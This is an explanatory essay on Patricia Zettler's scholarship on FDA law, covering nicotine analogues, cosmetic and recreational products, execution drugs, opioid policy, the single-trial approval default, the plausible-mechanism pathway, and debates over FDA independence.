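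Companies soon found a way around the new wording. Congress had also defined nicotine by its chemical name and formula, so a slightly different molecule might not count as nicotine. In 2024 Zettler, Berman and two scientists, Sven Eric Jordt and Sairam Jabba, described a vape called Spree Bar in the journal *Tobacco Control*. It contained 6-methyl nicotine, which is nicotine with an extra methyl group (one carbon atom and three hydrogens). It was marketed as "PMTA exempt", meaning exempt from the application that a company must submit before it sells a new tobacco product.

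If the exemption claim is right, the 2018 argument becomes useful again. A vape that contains neither tobacco nor nicotine can't be a tobacco product, so the tobacco definition doesn't stop the FDA from treating it as a drug. Its design also seems to be strong evidence of intended use, because a vape that delivers a close chemical relative of nicotine has no obvious purpose other than to affect the body. Congress could add analogues to the definition, but chemists could then make a new one that it doesn't cover.

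### Products that treat nothing

Zettler brings these cases together in the 2021 article on non-therapeutic uses and asks how the FDA treats products that people use to change their appearance, improve their performance or enjoy themselves.

She first points out that the body-effects half of the definition doesn't mention disease or health. She then turns to evidence of intended use, which can come from almost any source. In a 2001 case, people had sold unlabelled nitrous oxide outside a rock concert without making any written claims. The court found that the setting gave buyers all the information they needed, and it treated the gas as a drug.

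Several exceptions narrow this broad authority:

- A cream that claims only to reduce the *appearance* of wrinkles is a cosmetic.
- Dietary supplements and tobacco products can make some claims about the body without becoming drugs.
- Off-label uses, such as students taking the attention-deficit drug Adderall to study, don't go through FDA review.
- In 2016 Congress removed software that encourages a healthy lifestyle from the device definition, as long as it has nothing to do with disease.

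Zettler's recorded comments on software are brief. She wrote that a video game meant to improve mental acuity is "likely no longer a device", but that little may have changed in practice because the FDA was already leaving many such products alone. No title on her Ohio State publication list mentions software, digital health or AI. The closest is a 2026 article with four co-authors, "Social media, addiction, and youth mental health".

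Some courts have suggested another limit, that a product's claims must be medical in some sense. The idea comes from lawsuits over wrinkle creams in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Zettler replies that those courts applied it loosely, even counting a promise to tighten the skin as medical, and that other courts haven't required it at all. She adds that Congress would hardly have needed to exclude wellness software if the FDA could regulate only medical products. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since Congress sometimes passes a law just to remove doubt.

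When a cosmetic use needs approval, the FDA weighs its benefits against its health risks as usual, and the trial results show that a small benefit can be enough for approval.

| Product and use | Improved with product | Improved with placebo | Known risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogaine, hair loss in men | 26% | 11% | Scalp irritation |
| Propecia, hair loss in men | 65% | 37% | Small increase in high-grade prostate cancer |
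| Botox Cosmetic, frown lines | About 80% | 3% | Spread of the toxin, which can be fatal |
| Kybella, double chin | 70% | About 19% | Facial nerve injury |

Rogaine did even less for women, with 19% reporting moderate regrowth compared with 7% on placebo. Some of the risks in the table became known only after approval, but the FDA did not withdraw any of these products. Zettler concludes from cases like these that the agency doesn't treat cosmetic benefits as dramatically less valuable than medical ones. It does sometimes distinguish between them, though, and until 2006 it allowed silicone breast implants for reconstruction but not for cosmetic enlargement.

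Zettler partly acknowledges the limits of her evidence. Most of her examples are cosmetic, and she warns that the FDA might judge performance enhancers or recreational drugs differently. The approvals also provide little evidence about products that companies never submitted because they expected the FDA to reject them.

Whether the FDA should be this generous depends on whether it is worse to approve a bad product or to keep a good one off the market. One view is that the agency should be stricter about cosmetic uses, because smoother skin is not worth a risk of death. The opposing view is that it can be more lenient about them, because anyone can decline Botox, whereas a patient may have only one drug for her disease and little real choice. Zettler thinks the purposes of FDA review are compatible with either approach, which leaves the agency a lot of freedom but not much guidance. She also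 notes that the argument from free choice assumes the product isn't addictive, so it applies poorly to nicotine.

### Execution drugs and the limits of the definition

The most serious objection to Zettler's broad reading is that it has no obvious limit. In the 2000 tobacco case, Justice Stephen Breyer noted that the device definition, read literally, could include thermal pyjamas. In 2019, the Department of Justice's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, considered whether the FDA could regulate the means of execution. Its examples included electric chairs and gas chambers, which affect the functions of the body.

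The dispute had started with lethal injection. In 2017 the FDA told Texas that a drug it had imported for executions was unapproved and misbranded, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Addresses FDA Jurisdiction Over Capital Punishment Drugs*. The Office of Legal Counsel disagreed, relying on the tobacco case. There, the Supreme Court had reasoned that if cigarettes were drugs or devices, the FDA would have to ban them, because they could never be safe for their intended use. Congress had passed several laws on the assumption that cigarettes would stay on sale, so the Court concluded that it couldn't have wanted a ban. The office applied the same logic to executions, which the law also permits. The FDA Law Blog notes that the opinion also covers gallows and firing-squad firearms.

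Zettler and Seema Shah responded in 2021 with "Broader Implications of Eliminating FDA Jurisdiction Over Execution Drugs". The implications might be broad because, if a product escapes regulation when it could never pass a safety review, the most dangerous products have the strongest case for exemption. A seller of recreational drugs could try the same argument.

But the tobacco ruling also depended on decades of legislation about cigarettes, and few other products have a similar history. A year after that ruling, the court in the nitrous oxide case still treated a recreational gas as a drug. So the Justice Department's reasoning may apply to executions without weakening the FDA's authority over vapes or brain stimulators very much.

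Judges may be a bigger problem for the FDA than the Justice Department is. In *Genus Medical Technologies v. FDA* (2021), the agency claimed it could regulate a product as a drug even if the product also met the definition of a device. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the FDA must regulate such products as devices. Zettler, Eli Adashi and Glenn Cohen called the ruling "divisive" in the title of a journal article that year.

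In 2018 Zettler predicted that the FDA might keep winning these disputes even if courts abandoned *Chevron*, the doctrine that required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. She noted that courts had deferred to the FDA before *Chevron* existed. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in June 2024, so if a company argues that its headset for healthy people isn't a device, a judge will have to decide independently what the definition means.

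## How should the FDA decide, and who should control it?

Once a product is clearly a drug, the FDA has to decide whether to approve it. Zettler has written about what evidence the agency should use in these decisions, whether it should consider anything besides safety and effectiveness, and how much influence politicians should have.

### Opioids and the people who aren't patients

FDA reviewers weigh a drug's benefits and risks for its intended patients using a Benefit-Risk Framework that behavioural and decision scientists helped create, according to Eggers, Krishnamurti and Fischhoff (2026) in *Applied behavioral and decision sciences*. The framework covers how serious the condition is, what other treatments exist, what benefits the trials showed, and what the risks are and how to manage them.

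This method works poorly for opioids because many of the people they harm were never patients. A teenager who takes pills from a parent's medicine cabinet doesn't appear in any clinical trial. *Mind the gap! Addressing unresolved aspects of abuse potential evaluation*, an article about psychedelic drugs, calls patients the "intended population" and people who misuse a drug the "unintended population". The FDA has specialists who assess a drug's potential for abuse, but the division responsible for the disease the drug treats weighs the benefits and risks and decides whether to approve it.

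Zettler, Margaret Foster Riley and Aaron Kesselheim criticised this approach in "Implementing a Public Health Perspective in FDA Drug Regulation" (2018). According to Georgia State University's summary, they thought the FDA relied too heavily on clinical trials. Researchers want the patients in a trial to be similar, so they might test a painkiller only on people with lower back pain, although doctors will prescribe it to many others. Trials also overlook wider effects such as addiction. Zettler and her co-authors wanted the FDA to use other evidence, such as studies of a drug's effect on public health, more often and more consistently, both when it approves drugs and when it decides whether to withdraw them.

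The FDA can consider a drug's effects on the population more easily when withdrawing it than when approving it. Nobody can study those effects before the drug goes on sale, so at approval the agency would have to extrapolate from similar drugs. It may also be unfair that a patient who would take an opioid safely could lose it because other people wouldn't. And the statute requires the FDA to judge safety under the conditions of use on the label, which gives a manufacturer some basis for arguing that misuse shouldn't count. The agency has moved in Zettler's direction anyway. In 2019 draft guidance, it said it would consider the wider public health effects of opioids, including risks to people other than the patient.

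In 2023 Zettler, Micah Berman and colleagues wrote an external review of the FDA's regulation of opioid painkillers. She has also continued to study opioid treatment agreements like the ones Ohio requires. According to the title of a 2024 article on the Ohio State University Moritz College of Law publication list, the agreements "do not change" clinicians' permissive attitudes to cannabis use by patients on long-term opioids. The title of a 2026 article on the same list, about exemptions for cancer and terminal illness, describes the requirements as "unreasonable policies".

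### Should the FDA try to encourage innovation?

In 2016 the FDA approved eteplirsen for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease, although its outside advisers had voted against the drug. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* recounts how the director of the agency's drug centre overruled her scientific reviewers. One of her concerns was that, without approval, the company couldn't afford to keep studying eteplirsen and similar drugs.

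Sachs, Price and Zettler (2024) argue in *Rethinking Innovation at FDA* that the agency should not give innovation separate weight when it judges safety and effectiveness. The FDA had publicly defended several controversial approvals partly on the ground that they would support innovation in the field. But the legal standard is whether a drug is safe and effective, and a drug does not work better because its sales will fund the next one.

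Sachs and her co-authors are more flexible about the agency's other work. The FDA can hardly avoid affecting innovation, because it decides, for example, which drugs qualify for faster review and which get extra years without generic competition. They think policymakers could reasonably give the agency a larger or smaller role in such matters, but that its structure should change either way so that it has the right expertise. That seems sensible, since a reviewer who can tell whether a drug slows muscle loss may not be good at predicting what investors will do.

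The USC Schaeffer Center, a health policy research centre, is more enthusiastic about the FDA promoting innovation. In a white paper that cites the article, it calls this "a core part of FDA's mission" and points out that the statute directs the agency to act promptly and efficiently as well as to protect the public. The disagreement may be smaller than it sounds, because the center also wants the FDA to keep rigorous standards, and most of its proposals are for measures such as clearer guidance, which Sachs and colleagues do not rule out.

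In a 2025 *JAMA* article, Zettler and colleagues opposed proposals to lower the approval standard or to separate safety from effectiveness. They argued that strict standards can help innovation by rewarding companies for finding out whether their drugs work. According to Craven (2025), in *Experts warn against decoupling safety and effectiveness from FDA approval*, they wrote that all drugs carry risks and that no risk is acceptable if the drug does nothing. They also rejected the claim that looser rules would empower patients, arguing that patients would have more drugs to choose from but less evidence for choosing between them.

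### One trial or two

In 1962 Congress required companies to provide "substantial evidence" that their drugs work. The FDA read this as requiring at least two adequate and well-controlled trials. In 1997 Congress clarified that one trial could be enough if other evidence confirmed the result, such as evidence from animal studies, a related disease or similar drugs. By 2020 more than half of newly approved drugs rested on a single pivotal trial (a main trial designed to show that the drug works), according to STAT's *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs*.

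So single-trial approval was already common when the FDA made it the default. Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, told STAT about the plan in December 2025. He and Vinay Prasad, who ran the FDA's Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research, announced the new default in the *New England Journal of Medicine* the following February. The FDA can still ask for a second trial, but it now needs a reason to do so, whereas companies previously had to explain why one trial was enough.

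Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, concede that a second trial protects against chance findings of benefit. Under the usual statistical threshold, a drug that does nothing has a 250 in 10,000 chance of looking beneficial in one trial, but only about a 6 in 10,000 chance in both of two trials. They argue that this protection matters less than it used to because companies now rarely test substances at random, and instead know what a drug is supposed to do in the body and can measure whether it does.

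How much the second trial helps therefore depends on how many of the drugs work. Suppose companies test 100 drugs, of which 20 work, and each trial detects a working drug 90% of the time. With one trial, 18 good drugs and two useless ones will pass on average. With two, about 16 good drugs will pass and almost certainly no useless ones. Defenders of the old rule should weigh the loss of two good drugs against the benefit of removing the useless ones. If 80 of the 100 drugs worked, the chance of any useless drug passing a single trial would be only about half, and there would be much less reason to require a second.

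Prasad and Makary's best example is imatinib, a leukaemia drug approved in 2001 on the basis of blood counts. It worked so well that the drop in deaths was visible in national cancer statistics. But few drugs are like imatinib. BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* notes that the new default could extend single-trial approval to fields where it has been unusual, including psychiatry and metabolic disease. *From Signal to Certainty* argues that the cancer model transfers badly to COPD, a lung disease whose biology is poorly understood. COPD drugs have an estimated 16% chance of reaching the market, the lowest of eleven disease areas.

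Makary also told STAT that one well-designed trial can have the same statistical power as two. A large trial with a much stricter threshold can match the false-positive rate of two ordinary trials. Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, said that many of the heart trials he worked on had essentially done this. But the February article doesn't set a stricter threshold for the single trial. And even a huge trial can't reveal a flaw that affects the whole trial, such as a badly chosen comparison group.

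The Alzheimer's drug aducanumab shows what a second trial can add. *Should the two‐trial paradigm still be the gold standard in drug assessment?* describes how the drug's developers ran two identical trials, one positive and one negative. If they had run only the positive one, nobody would have seen the conflicting result. The example is complicated because the developers had stopped the trials early, and the FDA approved the drug in 2021 despite the negative trial.

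The leaders also had practical reasons. A pivotal trial costs an estimated $30 million to $150 million and can take years. They thought lower costs would speed up drug development and weaken the industry's excuse for high prices. They also argued that reviewers could examine a single trial more carefully, and that one good trial is better than two bad ones. The last point is true, but the FDA could also ask for two good trials.

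When STAT asked Zettler about the plan, she said that even the existing policy had drawn criticism for accepting one trial too often and "setting the bar too low for effectiveness". Some other legal experts doubted that the FDA could set aside the two-trial standard altogether, while Eva Temkin, an FDA lawyer at the firm Arnold & Porter, thought the law might be flexible enough. Zettler returned to the subject in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2026 with Rachel Sachs and Reshma Ramachandran, a physician at Yale. Their title, "Opportunities and Risks of a Single-Trial Default for FDA Drug Approval", suggests they don't dismiss the idea.

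The way the FDA adopted the policy caused nearly as much trouble as the policy itself. Two agency sources told STAT that the FDA had not consulted its scientific staff on the press release, though Makary said they supported the initiative. Richard Pazdur, the FDA's top drug regulator, announced his retirement in December 2025 and later told the *Wall Street Journal* that the change and its announcement were among his reasons. Tracy Beth Høeg, a close aide to Makary, replaced him. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) quotes the former FDA official Peter Pitts asking whether the two men had dreamed up the policy on their own. Califf found the scientific factors they listed reasonable but said a short journal article couldn't provide all the necessary detail.

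The FDA gave more detail in June 2026, when it issued revised draft guidance as part of Operation TrialBlazer. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) describes the operation as an HHS programme to speed up clinical research. King & Spalding's *FDA Signals Greater Flexibility for Single Trial Drug Approvals* describes the draft as moving away from the two-trial default and expanding the circumstances in which the FDA may accept a single trial. On this account, the draft is a little more cautious than the February announcement.

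### Treatments made for one patient

Some treatments can't be tested in even one conventional trial. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a gene-editing therapy designed for his mutation and meant only for him, so there was no one to put in a control group.

Makary and Prasad proposed a "plausible mechanism" pathway for such treatments in November 2025. The developer would identify the biological fault that causes the disease, design a therapy to act on it, and confirm that the therapy had reached its target. The patient would then have to improve compared with the known course of the untreated disease. Success in several patients, each given a slightly different version of the therapy, could support approval. According to Katten's *Unlocking Bespoke Product Approvals*, the two officials were responding to complaints that existing rules were too demanding and held back innovation.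 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, presented the framework as a way to speed up cures.

The FDA followed with draft guidance on February 23, 2026. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a "Plausible Mechanism" Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) says it covers individualised therapies, and Pharmaceutical Commerce (2026) says it is for cases with too few patients for a randomised trial. The guidance deals mainly with gene editing and short strands of genetic material that change how a cell reads a faulty gene.

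The weak point is the comparison with the untreated disease. If every untreated child with a condition dies before age two, a healthy treated four-year-old is strong evidence. But if some untreated children decline quickly and others stay stable for years, one child's good result could be luck. Friends of Cancer Research's *US FDA's plausible mechanism framework may exclude patients it aims to help* reports that the Muscular Dystrophy Association asked the FDA to explain what records of untreated patients it would accept and how developers should use them. The National Organization for Rare Disorders added that the FDA had rejected such records before, even when the National Institutes of Health had collected them. For very rare diseases, good records may not exist.

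Which treatments qualify also matters. The November proposal concentrated on rare and fatal diseases but left room for common ones with no alternative treatment. Common diseases usually have enough patients for a trial, so the reason for the exception mostly disappears for them. "Refining FDA's Plausible Mechanism Framework, Part 1", a June 2026 *Health Affairs* article that Zettler's law school lists with her recent press, addresses which treatments qualify. Its subtitle refers to explaining the draft guidance and "clarifying the framework's scope".

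### Firings and reform

On April 1, 2025, less than three months after Zettler left HHS, the department fired about 3,500 FDA employees, nearly a fifth of the agency. It also forced out senior career officials, including the heads of the biologics and tobacco centres. Zettler and Cortez (2025) discuss these losses in *The FDA's Crisis is Everyone's Crisis*, along with about 700 firings in February and a government-wide instruction to hire no more than one person for every four who left. HHS had also suggested reorganising the agency into five "shared services offices", which might have replaced its specialist centres, including the drug centre that Zettler once advised.

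Later that year Zettler, Ramachandran and Holly Fernandez Lynch published *Never Waste a Crisis* in the *Journal of Health Politics, Policy and Law*. It compares past FDA reforms with those of the second Trump administration and proposes principles for future ones. Crises have shaped the agency before. The 1938 Act followed the deaths of more than a hundred people from a medicine made with a toxic solvent, and the 1962 law followed the birth defects caused by thalidomide. In the early 1990s, after AIDS patients protested about slow approvals, Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers.

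Congress passed those laws, but the administration made most of the 2025 and 2026 changes itself, through firings, draft guidance and journal articles. In one article, Makary and Prasad promised to test ways of deciding on some drugs within weeks and to use AI to make reviews more efficient, as BioSpace's *Makary, Prasad Lay Out Mission for FDA in Journal Kennedy Called 'Corrupt'* reports. Such changes are quick to make, and a new commissioner can reverse them just as quickly. They also differed by product, since the same leaders asked for fewer drug trials but promised to demand more evidence for vaccines.

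### Independence

Seven former FDA commissioners have called for the agency to become independent. An independent agency usually sits outside any department, and the president can't dismiss its leaders without a good reason. If the FDA had been set up this way, HHS couldn't have fired its staff in April 2025.

In *Evaluating the Case Against FDA Independence* (2026), Zettler and Sachs accept that former officials and scholars have good reasons for wanting more independence, but also see advantages in the present structure. They think policymakers may be able to protect the decisions of career scientists without redesigning the whole agency. They recommend considering all the options, because a given form of independence may not be the best way to fix a given problem. Both worked for the HHS General Counsel under President Biden, so they know the present structure from the department's side.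 They also spoke at a symposium on politics and the FDA that the University of Utah College of Law held in September 2025.

One argument for keeping the FDA in HHS is that some of its choices are properly political. Under Scott Gottlieb, commissioner during the first Trump administration, the FDA sped up reviews of complex generic drugs and paid more attention to the illicit use of opioids. Both policies matched the president's goals, and voters can reasonably expect elections to affect such priorities. Another argument is legal consistency. Three former federal officials warned that an independent FDA would not be bound by the Department of Justice's policies, according to an opinion article in Issues & Insights (2019).

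Independence might also be hard to achieve. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress couldn't protect the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from being fired at will, so it might not be able to protect a single FDA commissioner either. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Worst of Both Worlds* (2026) notes that the Court's direction puts the future of independent agencies in general in doubt. It also points out that the fees companies pay don't protect the FDA from politics, since the agency stops collecting them during a government shutdown.

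The single-trial dispute is perhaps the best evidence for Zettler and Sachs's caution. The policy came from the FDA's own commissioner, reportedly over the objections of some agency scientists. An independent commissioner could have done the same thing and would have been harder to remove. A more direct remedy would be to protect the reviewers, for instance by requiring political appointees to give written reasons for overruling them. That wouldn't have stopped the mass firings, so addressing both problems would take more than one reform.

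Gottlieb warned in June 2026 that politicising the leadership of the FDA's medical product centres could end the United States' position as the regulator other countries follow. *Making the FDA Great Again Requires Rebuilding America's Scientific Infrastructure*, a July editorial, endorses his warning and describes Makary's departure as abrupt. *Post-Prasad, FDA Must Embrace Reform* (Marchand, 2026), an opinion article, says Prasad was due to leave in April and attacks him for making approvals slower and less predictable.

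President Trump nominated Heidi Overton, a physician, to succeed Makary. The White House withdrew her nomination in November, shortly before an expected Senate committee vote (Lupkin, 2026, *White House withdraws nominee for FDA commissioner*), leaving the FDA without a Senate-confirmed commissioner.
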